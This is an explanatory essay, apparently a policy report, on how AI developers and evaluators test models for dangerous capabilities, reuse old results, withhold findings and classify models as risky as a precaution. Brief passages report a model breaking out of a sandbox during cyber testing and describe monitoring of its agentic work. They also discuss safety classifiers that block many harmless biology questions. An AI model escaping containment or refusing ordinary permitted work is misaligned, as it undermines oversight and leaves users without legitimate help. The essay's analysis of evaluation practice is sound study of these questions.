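Some evaluators have adopted a standard intended to protect their independence. SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risks, helped develop this standard, the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1. SecureBio says AEF-1 covers access and resources, conflicts of interest, control over the analysis, transparency, and sensitive information. To meet it, SecureBio says it chooses its own methods, controls the interpretation in its public reports, discloses its funding, and states publicly if its access to a model was insufficient.

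Developers can read SecureBio's reports before publication and identify confidential business information. They have "no authority to redact our results to conceal performance or unfavorable findings", and SecureBio states whether any redactions materially affect its conclusions. This statement helps readers tell a deleted product name from a deletion that might change their view of the risk.

SecureBio's principles still let it decide when public disclosure is appropriate, so readers can't assume it will publish its own report or statement about every assessment. An evaluator's own rules also don't override a contract it has signed. If a developer insists on a right to block unfavourable findings, an evaluator with SecureBio's principles would have to change the contract or turn down the work.

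In its August 2025 report on third-party assessments, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, said that protocols for sharing findings while protecting proprietary information still needed work.

Developers can also withhold their own results for commercial reasons. Protecting trade secrets may justify hiding training data or harness details. It is a much weaker reason to hide a score on a test of dangerous capabilities, since competitors could learn little from the score alone about how to build the model. In either case, the public should learn that a commercial restriction applied, who imposed it, and whether the missing material affects the conclusion.

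### What a withholding notice should contain

A notice can be short, but it should at least include:

- **The test:** its name or general purpose, the model version, the date, and whether the evaluator finished it.
- **The reason:** unreliability, dangerous details, or a contract or commercial restriction. If the test was faulty, the notice should describe the fault.
- **The decision:** who decided to withhold the result, and whether they had already seen it.
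- **The effect on the conclusion:** whether the missing result could change the published conclusion, and what evidence supports that conclusion without it.
- **Independent access:** which outside body, if any, has seen the full result.
- **The next step:** what would make publication possible, such as a repeat test, a security fix or the end of a confidentiality period, and when the evaluator will review the decision.

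For a broken cyber test, an invented notice might read:

> We ran our network-attack test on the release version of the model on June 3. We are withholding the score because the harness lacked a tool that the model needed. Our safety team decided this after seeing the score. It was below our threshold, but we do not count it as evidence of safety. Our remaining cyber tests cover only written questions, so we cannot rule out that the model could attack a real network. No outside body has reviewed the logs. We will repeat the test by July 1 and publish the result.

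## Carrying an earlier assessment forward

Developers update their models more often than they can repeat a full set of dangerous-capability tests, so they often rely on an assessment of an earlier version. Newer models are usually more capable, so an old result tends to make the current model look safer than it is.

### When developers have to test again

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that nine developers state in their safety policies how often they will evaluate their models. Anthropic decides when to evaluate mainly by the calendar, OpenAI by what it is about to deploy, and Google DeepMind by whether a model has improved.

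The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* commits the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers every model that was public on a chosen date up to 30 days before publication. Just before the next report is due, the latest one may therefore describe the models that were public seven months earlier.

Anthropic must publish a separate analysis sooner if it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analysed. It must do the same within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. Anthropic itself decides what counts as significant. It expects to analyse similar models together and must justify the grouping.

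Anthropic's first policy set a testing interval of three months, and the company later disclosed that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late. In October 2024 it changed the interval to six months of accumulated improvements, or a fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms). Anthropic argued that the shorter interval had pushed its teams to test often instead of testing well. This is fair, because a recent test with weak elicitation can be less informative than an older one with strong elicitation. But the same update dropped a fixed sixfold safety buffer between the tested model and the threshold, because Anthropic didn't think anyone could predict the right size precisely. A longer interval needs a larger buffer, but Anthropic replaced the fixed one with informal estimates of future progress.

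The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires an assessment of every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, but sets no fixed interval for reassessment. OpenAI also reassesses an existing model if a change in how people can use it, such as releasing the weights or allowing fine-tuning, makes the earlier report "no longer reasonably applicable". Small updates and distilled models (smaller models trained to imitate a larger one) need a new assessment only if their capabilities increase by an unexpectedly large amount.

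OpenAI can't know that an update is unexpectedly capable unless it tests it, and it has automated tests for this purpose. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that it can now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. A rule based only on training compute could miss such improvements. OpenAI has also committed to reassessing its evaluations as needed when elicitation methods improve, but it set no deadline, so an outsider can't tell when a reassessment is overdue.

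These rules may soon change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This would require them to update their evidence during training, well before a release.

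Google DeepMind fully assesses a new frontier model before first releasing it outside the company, except for low-risk releases such as those to a few trusted testers. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires another full assessment of a later model version only if that version is materially more capable and the company believes the improvement could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. The September 2025 version of the framework required a further assessment whenever a model had meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance.

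The extra condition makes sense for a model far below every threshold, because even a large improvement might leave it harmless. The condition also gives the company more discretion, since outsiders can see a jump in benchmark scores but not what the company believes about its own risk case. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, similarly criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

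Google DeepMind does have a good rule for gradual change. After each round of post-training, it compares the model with the last version that went through a full assessment. Suppose a developer fully assesses a model and then releases six updates, each 10% better than the version before. If it compared each update only with the previous version, it might never see a material increase, although the sixth update would be 77% better than the model it had assessed.

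### The EU's conditions for reuse

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has the most detailed rules for applying one model's assessment to another. A developer compares the new model with a "safe reference model", which must normally have completed the Code's full assessment, and can treat the new one as "similarly safe or safer" for a particular risk if:

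- it foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm
- the new model scores no higher on relevant, up-to-date benchmarks, apart from negligible differences
- it knows of no difference in the model's design, capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that is likely to increase the risk
- it has no other reasonable grounds to think the risk is higher.

The developer must also leave a margin for measurement error and for anything it doesn't know about the reference model. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or put the new model through the full process. That rule matters because a discovery about one model can invalidate the assessments of several others.

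*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a developer that trains three models of different sizes at once. If the developer shows that the largest is safe and applies similar safeguards to the smaller two, it has little more to do for those two. This is a sensible use of the rule because the largest model is probably the most capable.

A developer that qualifies also faces less outside scrutiny. It can skip the independent external evaluation that the Code otherwise requires, according to an encyclopedia article on the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. It also doesn't have to publish a summary of its model report, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The public may therefore never see the evidence that the two models are similar.

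The benchmark condition offers little protection if the benchmarks are saturated, because a much more capable model could still meet it.

### Two releases that relied on earlier tests

OpenAI released o3-pro in June 2025 without a separate system card. In the release notes, OpenAI explained that o3-pro used the same underlying model as o3, and referred readers to the o3 system card from April. Readers therefore knew which assessment OpenAI was relying on and why.

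However, o3-pro was designed to think for longer than o3, and more computation can improve results even when the underlying model stays the same. The notes included no results showing how much the extra thinking helped on tests of dangerous capabilities. OpenAI may have tested this before the o3 release, for example by giving o3 extra computation, but a reader would have had to search the older document to find out.

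Anthropic disclosed more about Claude Opus 4.1, which it released in August 2025, less than three months after Opus 4. Its *System Card Addendum: Claude Opus 4.1* (2025) explained the two conditions, dating from October 2024, under which Anthropic had to run a comprehensive assessment. Opus 4.1 met neither, so Anthropic kept the safeguards it had applied to Opus 4. It also voluntarily ran automated tests on the new model and published the results.

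The Opus 4.1 approach is the better of the two because a reader can check the stated rule and compare some new results with the old ones. It also relied on an assessment that had already led to stronger safeguards. Carrying forward a conclusion that a model is harmless requires much better evidence.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers three new models, Sol, Terra and Luna, and classifies all three as High capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk. Models covered in the same report don't necessarily share test results. If a developer applies the largest model's results to the others, it should say so for each test.

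### Why medical statisticians stopped doing this by default

Statisticians used to fill gaps in clinical trial data in the same way. Suppose a trial measures patients every month for a year and one of them leaves after the third month. Under a method called last observation carried forward (LOCF), the statistician copies that patient's third-month result into every later month. LOCF is simple and keeps every patient in the analysis. Many researchers also thought it was cautious, because it doesn't count any improvement after a patient leaves.

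LOCF isn't cautious if patients get worse over time. Suppose a dementia drug has no effect, so patients with and without it lose one point a month on a memory test, or 12 points over the year. The drug causes nausea, and 40% of the patients taking it leave after three months, compared with 10% of those taking a placebo. With LOCF, the average loss is 8.4 points in the drug group (0.6 × 12 + 0.4 × 3) and 11.1 points in the placebo group (0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × 3). The drug appears to reduce the loss by 2.7 points only because it makes more patients leave before their scores fall further.

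LOCF also treats the copied values as measurements, which can make confidence intervals too narrow. Patients often leave because of how they are doing, so their data are missing for reasons related to the outcome.

*The Prevention and Treatment of Missing Data in Clinical Trials*, a 2010 report by a panel of the US National Research Council, advises researchers not to use last observation carried forward (LOCF) as their main method unless they can justify its assumptions scientifically. For instance, carrying forward an earlier height measurement is reasonable for an adult but not for a child.

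Several methods have taken its place. A mixed model for repeated measures uses every available visit to estimate how each group changes over time. In multiple imputation, the statistician fills each gap with several plausible values, analyses each completed data set, and combines the results so that the uncertainty about the missing values widens the interval. Both methods usually assume that the observed data account for why values are missing. Statisticians therefore add sensitivity analyses, such as a tipping-point analysis, which finds how bad the missing results would have to be to overturn the conclusion.

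Researchers also try to reduce gaps in the data by continuing to measure patients who stop taking the drug. Under international guidance from 2019, ICH E9(R1), researchers specify before the trial exactly what they want to estimate, including how the analysis will account for patients who stop the drug early.

A developer can use the trend across earlier models to estimate a range for the new one, and label it as a projection. It can also state the tipping point, for example: "Our conclusion would change if this version can complete tasks four times as long as its predecessor could." An expert who thinks such a jump is plausible then knows that the old assessment isn't enough. A projection can't replace a test, however, because it can miss a model that breaks the trend, which is the kind the developer most needs to find.

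### How quickly an old figure becomes misleading

If a capability doubles every d months, a figure that is t months old is too low by a factor of 2^(t/d). With a doubling time of four months, a six-month-old figure is too low by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8, so a time horizon of 10 hours would have become about 28 hours.

| Age of the figure | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 3 months |
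|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 times too low | 1.7 times too low | 2 times too low |
| 6 months | 1.8 times too low | 2.8 times too low | 4 times too low |
| 12 months | 3.3 times too low | 8 times too low | 16 times too low |

METR's estimates of how long time horizons take to double range from about seven months for the period since 2019 to about three months for the period since 2024. A year-old figure would still give a rough idea of the present at the slower rate, but would be of little use at the faster one.

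These factors describe the most capable models available at a given time, so they don't apply to a model that hasn't changed. An unchanged model's result can still become too low if people learn to get more out of the model, but that usually happens for different reasons and at a different speed. For a successor, the right factor depends on how much better it is than the earlier model, which the developer would have to measure.

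The same formula can help a developer decide when an assessment should expire. If the last measurement was h and the threshold is T, the trend reaches the threshold after d × log₂(T/h) months. For example, if a model had a time horizon of 8 hours and the threshold is 32 hours, the trend reaches the threshold after two doublings, or eight months at a doubling time of four months. If the upper end of the confidence interval was 16 hours, only one doubling remains from there, which takes four months. The developer should use the shorter period, so that the assessment expires and a new test is done before the model reaches the threshold.

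### Old inspections in new ratings

England's Care Quality Commission (CQC) inspects hospitals, care homes and doctors' surgeries, and rates them from "inadequate" to "outstanding". Under a framework it introduced in late 2023, inspectors could assess only some aspects of a service at a time. CQC then filled in the missing scores from the service's previous rating and combined them with the new scores to calculate a current rating.

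Carrying earlier scores forward could hide a decline. CQC judged whether a service was safe by scoring eight statements from 1 to 4, and a total of at least 63% of the available points counted as "good". Suppose a care home was previously rated good, with a 3 for each statement. Inspectors return, assess three of the statements, and score each one 2 because they find shortfalls. The other five keep their 3s, so the total is 21 out of 32, or 66%, and the home is still "good". If those five had also dropped to 2, the total would be 50%, and the rating would fall to "requires improvement".

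The British government asked Penny Dash, a doctor and health-service leader, to review the regulator. In her interim report in July 2024, she raised concerns that CQC used earlier inspections, often several years old, to calculate current ratings, and she criticised the lack of clarity about its method. Some ratings were not based on any recent inspection, and the oldest for an NHS hospital was about ten years old. CQC had never rated about one in five of the services it could inspect. Its inspections had fallen from about 16,000 in 2019–20 to about 7,000 in 2023–24.

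Dash's final report in October 2024 recommended that CQC explain how it calculates ratings and be more transparent about ratings that combine several years of inspections. A family choosing a care home would want to know which parts of a rating are new. A new overall rating can hide this even if every score in it was correct when an inspector gave it.

An AI developer could make the same mistake by combining this month's cyber results with last year's biology results in a single risk rating. The bias would probably be worse, because care homes can improve or decline, whereas successive AI models usually become more capable.

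### Retesting, restating and withdrawing results

The best alternative to carrying a result forward is to test the old and new models together. METR did this in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), when it retested earlier models on a new, larger set of tasks. GPT-5's estimated time horizon rose from 137 minutes to 214, and Claude Opus 4.5's rose from 289 to 320. Neither model had changed, so the differences came from the tasks and the way METR ran them.

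Comparing GPT-5's old figure with the new one for Opus 4.5 would have suggested that the horizon had grown 2.3 times. On the new tasks alone, it had grown 1.5 times. An outdated figure for an old model can therefore exaggerate progress, although an outdated figure used for a new model usually understates its ability.

Retesting is expensive and may become impossible once a developer retires a model. An evaluator should therefore save a few widely used models as reference points, or at least keep the full transcripts to score again.

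Sometimes the evaluator can correct a figure without running the model again. In March 2026, METR corrected its statistical modelling, which lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%, as it explained in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 14.5 hours to about 12. METR restated the earlier values, so its own series remained consistent, but articles and forecasts that had quoted 14.5 hours were not updated automatically. People who reuse a figure should therefore record which version they used.

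METR's own chart can also become out of date. It added Claude Mythos Preview on May 8, 2026, and as of September 2 it had no figure for newer models such as Claude Opus 5. The Mythos Preview result came from tests in March. Someone who took it as the state of the art in November would be using an eight-month-old figure, which would be too low by a factor of four if the doubling time is four months. Putting the test date beside each result would make this mistake easier to avoid.

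Nobody should carry forward scores from a faulty test. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems on which developers competed for two years. In February 2026, OpenAI said it was no longer a good measure of coding ability. The Decoder reported that OpenAI had audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September.

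The bad tests affect at least 82 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark. They lower scores, while contamination raises them. OpenAI chose to check problems that models often failed, so the error rate is probably lower in the rest of the set. Adding or subtracting a fixed amount won't correct old scores, because each model may have seen different problems and failed different tests.

In June 2026, Epoch AI published a second version of FrontierMath, its benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. The new version addressed errors in 42% of the problems, and its hardest tier has 43 problems instead of 50. Scores on the original set come from a different test, so a developer comparing an older model with a new one needs to run both on the corrected version.

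An evaluator that withdraws a score should leave the entry in place, with the date and the reason, so that readers can tell which earlier conclusions depended on it. The developer should then reopen any assessment in which the score was important.

### When reuse is sound

The developer first needs evidence that the new version is no more capable in the relevant field. General benchmarks may not be enough, since a model could improve at biology without gaining much elsewhere. A short version of the original dangerous-capability test is better if it isn't saturated and the elicitation is at least as good as before.

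Finding no statistically significant difference is weak evidence that two models are equally capable. Suppose the old model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and the new one answers 63 of another 100. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 10 points worse to 17 points better. If a 5-point improvement would matter, the test hasn't ruled it out. Even if the models got equal scores, each would need to answer more than 500 questions before the developer could rule out a 5-point improvement at 95% confidence. Giving both models the same questions and comparing their answers one by one usually reduces the number of questions needed.

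For an earlier assessment to carry forward, the test and the threat also have to be the same. If a developer fixes a broken task or raises the token budget, it has changed the test and should rerun the old model on the new version. The threat can change even if the model doesn't, for example if the developer connects the model to laboratory equipment or publishes its weights. A new attack method can also change the threat if it lets less skilled people use the model's existing knowledge.

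A carried-forward result should keep its original date and the name of the version the evaluator tested. Otherwise, each new report makes the evidence look recent. If the report for version 5 relies on the report for version 4, which relied on tests of version 3, the developer should cite the tests of version 3 and compare version 5 directly with version 3.

The developer should set the expiry date when it completes the original assessment, because a reassuring result gives it an incentive to avoid retesting. Large changes to the model or its use should bring the date forward. After the expiry date, the developer can test again or treat the question as open, but it shouldn't present the old conclusion as current.

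Each result needs a label showing whether anyone has tested the current version. "No change" is ambiguous because it could mean that a new test gave the same result or that there was no new test.

| Label | What the developer did | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Reassessed and unchanged | Repeated the full assessment on the present version and reached the same conclusion | "Version 5 tested May 4. Still below the threshold." |
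| Compared with an earlier version | Ran a shorter test on both versions and found no meaningful increase | "Full assessment of version 3 on January 12. Short comparison with version 5 on May 4. Expires June 12." |
| Not reassessed | Ran no relevant test on the present version | "Conclusion from version 3, tested January 12. No tests of version 5. Expires June 12." |
| Withdrawn | Found that the earlier result was unreliable | "Result of January 12 withdrawn on May 4 because of errors in the answer key. No current conclusion." |

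If an overall risk rating combines results with different labels, the developer should list those results beside the rating and give the date of the oldest one the conclusion depends on. For example, a rating based on new cyber tests and a year-old biology test should show the biology test's date, because its assessment of biological risk is a year old.

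## Classifying a model as risky because the risk cannot be ruled out

When an assessment has expired or a test was inconclusive, the developer still has to decide which safeguards the model gets. It can use a precautionary classification, which applies a threshold's safeguards whenever the developer cannot rule out that the model has reached that threshold. Anthropic and OpenAI both did this in 2025 and 2026, but their rules differ in a way that matters when a test breaks.

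### Two versions of the rule

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it explained that its policy required stronger protections if a model had reached a threshold or if the company had not yet determined that the model was "sufficiently far below" it. Under this rule, a missing or broken test leads to more safeguards, because the developer can't show that the model is far enough below the threshold.

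OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes "canary thresholds" on three cybersecurity tests. Passing all three is necessary for High capability but not sufficient. Once a model passes them all, OpenAI can no longer rule out High capability, so it treats the model as High. Earlier models had each missed at least one threshold.

Here a broken test can instead keep safeguards off, for example if the harness lacks a tool and the model misses one canary threshold as a result. OpenAI has two partial protections against this. Its Safety Advisory Group and leadership consider evidence besides the scores. The company also counts refusals as successes when it compares a model with a threshold, so a model can't stay below it by declining to answer.

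### Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard, which protects against misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and against theft of the model's weights. All its earlier models had been under the weaker ASL-2 standard. Anthropic had not determined whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3. According to its report *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic had started preparing the ASL-3 protections early because it expected models after Claude Sonnet 3.7 to come closer to the threshold for requiring them.

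The ASL-3 protections included classifiers that block a narrow class of weapons-related content, a bug bounty for jailbreaks, and more than 100 security controls, including a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model's weights. Anthropic ruled out the need for the next level of protections, and kept the option of removing the ASL-3 protections if later tests put Opus 4 below the threshold. It called the decision proactive, although its own rule seems to have left it little choice while it was unclear whether Opus 4 had reached the threshold.

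Two months later, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks on a computer, as High capability in biology and chemistry. High meant that the model could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" of that, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), and the results were mixed:

- On virology troubleshooting questions, the model scored no higher than its predecessors.
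- On questions about faulty laboratory protocols, it scored higher than earlier models but below the median expert's 42%.
- On ten hard questions that depend on searching the literature, which SecureBio chose because o3 usually failed them, it answered four correctly. OpenAI's o3 averaged 1.5.
- Experts from the company Signature Science found no significant help with designing new, feasible threats.

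The agent scored below o3 on two other sets of SecureBio's questions, but during those sets it apparently changed and began answering after one short reasoning step. Those scores are therefore poor evidence of what the model could do when it worked normally.

OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High because its previous models were already close to that threshold, and a series of improvements that each look minor can carry a model over it. The blog AI Lab Watch observed in *ChatGPT Agent* that the new model performed much like o3, which OpenAI had not classified as High. If ChatGPT agent deserved the precaution, o3 probably deserved it almost as much. But a developer worried about gradual change has to start taking precautions at some point, and waiting for a dramatic jump would have been worse. Fortune (2025) quoted a member of OpenAI's staff who couldn't say for sure that the model was dangerous,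 but thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release it without comprehensive safeguards.

OpenAI treated GPT-5's reasoning model the same way in August 2025 and was still treating new models as High in biology in February 2026.

### GPT-5.3-Codex

GPT-5.3-Codex, from February 2026, was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. A model at that level removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating a whole operation against a reasonably well-defended target.

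OpenAI had not classified the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, as High because it lacked operational consistency. OpenAI associates consistency with CVE-Bench, a test that contains real vulnerabilities in web applications. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% on it and GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87%. OpenAI ran 34 of the 40 challenges three times each, so the gap is about three attempts out of 102, which chance could easily explain. GPT-5.3-Codex improved more on OpenAI's cyber range, where it solved 12 of the 15 simulated scenarios at least once in 16 attempts, compared with eight for GPT-5.2-Codex.

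OpenAI could have cited either of two facts as a reason not to classify the model as High. The security company Irregular tested the model on CyScenarioBench, which involves planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks under realistic constraints, and the model solved none of the challenges. OpenAI's own range also had no hardened targets with active defences. OpenAI published both facts and still applied the safeguards, including account monitoring and identity checks for people who often use the riskier functions.

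In the same system card, OpenAI reached a firmer conclusion about AI self-improvement, writing that its results allowed it to rule out High.

### GPT-6 Astra

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability, the level above High, in GPT-6 Astra. The model's classification went from a precaution to a finding in 25 days. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two ways to meet the Critical threshold. A model can find and exploit unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

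The evidence was expert assessments and a few days of internal tests. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, isolated its test environments, and began monitoring all of the model's agentic work, including during training. OpenAI applied these controls before the public could use the model, which was sensible because a model with these capabilities can do damage during testing.

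OpenAI then collected better evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known vulnerabilities, but OpenAI suspected contamination and built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on this version than GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a hardened browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host machine, and it took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account. On September 1, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the Critical threshold.

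Previously unknown flaws are persuasive evidence because a model can't have memorised them. The examples don't cover the "many" critical systems that the threshold requires, but OpenAI based its conclusion on the whole investigation. OpenAI released Astra two days later with restricted access to the most advanced cyber functions.

### Why Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 was below a threshold

In June 2026, Anthropic faced a similar question about biology and answered it differently. Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has added safeguards for general use. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make known weapons. To meet CB-2, which covers novel weapons, a model would have to replace the rare experts a well-funded team would otherwise need to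 recruit.

For CB-1, Anthropic followed the precautionary rule. It found it hard to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5 had crossed the threshold, so it treated the model as if it had. For CB-2, it concluded that Mythos 5 had not crossed the threshold, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models.

The evidence for crossing the threshold came partly from an exercise in which six biologists, each paired with an expert in language models, planned how to protect rice from an engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease and three were generalists. Two of the generalist teams beat all the specialist teams. The teams took 16 hours to produce plans that expert graders estimated would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

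Anthropic thought this suggested that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. The result is compatible with that reading, since generalists would take the top two places 20% of the time (3/6 × 2/5) if expertise made no difference. But six teams are too few to establish it, and because every team had the model, the exercise didn't measure how far ahead the specialists would have been without it.

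Anthropic judged that the model fell short because it was weak at open-ended ideas and strategic judgement. Its ideas mostly recombined published knowledge. It also carried out plans despite having detected flaws in them, and it missed how errors build up over a long project. In a separate trial, five teams used the model to plan a catastrophic biological attack, and stress-testing found critical gaps in every plan. Anthropic also gave less weight to impressive test results because AI models often do worse in real work and getting the best out of them takes scientific skill.

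These are reasonable grounds for a best estimate but weaker grounds for ruling a capability out, because a well-funded team could supply the missing skill and Anthropic could not test whether the model's biological designs would work. Anthropic thought that the model might already be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas. If it had applied the CB-1 standard to CB-2, it would probably have treated the threshold as crossed.

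Anthropic added safeguards anyway. It used new classifiers to send frontier biology questions to a less capable model, and planned a trusted access programme for vetted researchers. It kept its existing security controls, although it acknowledged that a determined state could have a significant chance of gaining access to the unprotected model, for instance by stealing its weights. In September, Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty", and kept the same biological safeguards.

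gentic.news' *Anthropic's CB-2 Gap Shows Biorisk Thresholds Need Intermediate Warning Levels*, an AI-generated summary of a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a bias in thresholds like CB-2. Nobody can ethically test whether a model helps someone build and release a new weapon. To conclude that a model has crossed, a developer needs evidence about nearly the whole process, but a single missing step is enough to conclude that it hasn't. The post proposes intermediate warning levels based on things a developer can measure, such as how much time the model saves or how often experts must correct it. Cutting 72.5 working days (the graders' average) to 16 hours could have triggered such a level. The drawback is that a large saving on a harmless task might not carry over to a dangerous one, so some warnings would be false.

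### Weighing the cost of a mistake

A developer can justify acting without a finding by comparing the costs of the two possible errors. Let p be the probability that the model has the dangerous capability, H the expected harm if it does and has no extra safeguards, and C the cost of the safeguards. If the safeguards would prevent all of that harm, they are worth applying when:

p × H > C

Suppose p is 5%, H is 100 units and C is 2 units. The expected harm is 5 units, so the developer should apply the safeguards, even though the model is 95% likely not to have the capability. The break-even probability is C/H, or 2%. If p were 1%, the expected harm would be 1 unit, which is less than C, so the safeguards would not be worth applying.

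The decision therefore depends on whether p is above or below 2%, and "we cannot rule it out" is compatible with 1%, 5% or 50%. An upper confidence bound doesn't give p either, because it applies to the model's success rate on the tested task, not to the probability that the model has the wider capability. To get p, the developer needs an estimate from before the test of how likely the model is to have the capability, and an estimate of how often the test would detect it.

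The table shows the expected harm after a reassuring result, if H is 100 and the test never raises a false alarm.

| Probability before the test | Test detects the capability 90% of the time | Test detects it 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.4 units | 14.9 units |
| 10% | 1.1 units | 7.2 units |
| 5% | 0.5 units | 3.6 units |
| 2% | 0.2 units | 1.4 units |

If safeguards cost 2 units, a developer that starts from a probability of 10% should apply them after the weak test but not after the strong one. Two developers who agree about the test can still reach opposite decisions because they started from different probabilities. Both should publish their starting probability, even if it is only a range, so that others can tell what they disagree about.

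Safeguards rarely prevent all the harm. If they prevented only a third of it, the benefit in the original example would be about 1.7 units, less than their cost. A developer can also consider each safeguard separately, because cheap monitoring may be worthwhile at a probability too low to justify blocking a whole subject.

The rule is very demanding for catastrophic harms. If H is 10,000 units instead of 100, the break-even probability falls to 0.02%, and hardly any test could bring p below that. The developer would almost always apply the safeguards, and its decision would rest on the estimate of harm, which is usually the least certain of the three numbers.

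None of the developers published figures for this calculation. Anthropic came closest to this reasoning when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company expected to block many harmless requests and accepted this because misuse in biology could be catastrophic.

### Acting before the evidence is complete

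Governments face the same problem on a larger scale. The International AI Safety Report, a review by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls it the "evidence dilemma". If policymakers act early, they may impose measures that are ineffective or unnecessary. If they wait for conclusive evidence, harm may occur before they act, particularly when capabilities improve suddenly. The 2026 edition notes that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons.

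The first edition, in January 2025, described two ways to ease the dilemma. Some frameworks trigger particular safeguards when new evidence of risk appears, and others require developers to show that a model is safe before they release it. OpenAI's canary thresholds resemble the first approach, and Anthropic's 2025 rule resembles the second. The second approach protects people better when tests are poor, but it can delay a harmless model's release until someone knows how to test it.

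Precaution makes most sense when the harm would be irreversible but the safeguards can be undone, as when Anthropic loosened its biology classifier after two months of guarding against engineered pathogens. Precaution makes less sense when other evidence is good enough to settle the matter, as METR thought it was for GPT-5.6 Sol despite the failed time-horizon measurement. Some assumptions may also stay uncertain for years, so a developer that waits for proof could wait indefinitely. In 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its biology assessments rested on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a weapon.

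### Objections to precautionary classification

Precautionary classification may discourage good testing, because a developer that plans to apply the safeguards regardless has little reason to pay for a test that could settle the question. But safeguards are costly, so a developer that wants to remove them has a reason to test well. It also needs good tests to show that the model hasn't reached the next threshold, as Anthropic had to do for Opus 4. These incentives apply under Anthropic's 2025 rule but are weaker under canary thresholds, because a developer with weak tests may never have to apply the safeguards.

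The classification can also obscure the evidence. A model "treated as High" might be almost certainly dangerous or probably harmless. OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence about GPT-5.3-Codex, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "our first model that hits 'high'" for cybersecurity. On the day of the launch, Fortune (2026) presented the precaution as a finding when it reported that OpenAI believed the model was good enough to meaningfully enable real harm. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* was unsure how a model that had reached ASL-3 differed from one that Anthropic treated as if it had.

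Anthropic has added to this problem by reserving the right, once the matching safeguards are in place, to give less detail about whether a model has crossed a threshold. It argues that the answer then matters less to the overall risk. That is true while the safeguards hold, but if somebody steals the weights or finds a jailbreak, people will need to know how capable the unprotected model is.

Users bear much of the burden. thezvi complained in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions triggered a switch to a weaker model. In August 2026, Anthropic reduced those switches by about 85% in its own testing, but the model still wasn't usable for professional drug development. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including tasks with no obvious link to cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most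 powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that flagged tasks stop when users access the model through the programming interface.

Anthropic replies that the alternative was to delay Fable 5 for everyone by weeks or months. The 85% reduction only partly supports this defence. It shows that the burden was temporary for many people, but also that most of the early interruptions came from an imprecise classifier, which more work before launch might have improved.

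Finally, a warning can serve as advertising. A company that says its unreleased model may be too dangerous also implies that the model is very powerful. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning nearly four weeks before the launch. A developer can answer this suspicion by making real sacrifices. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and later published specific evidence, which a company interested only in publicity would have had less reason to do. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the classification of ChatGPT agent in *Risky Business* as an example for the industry.

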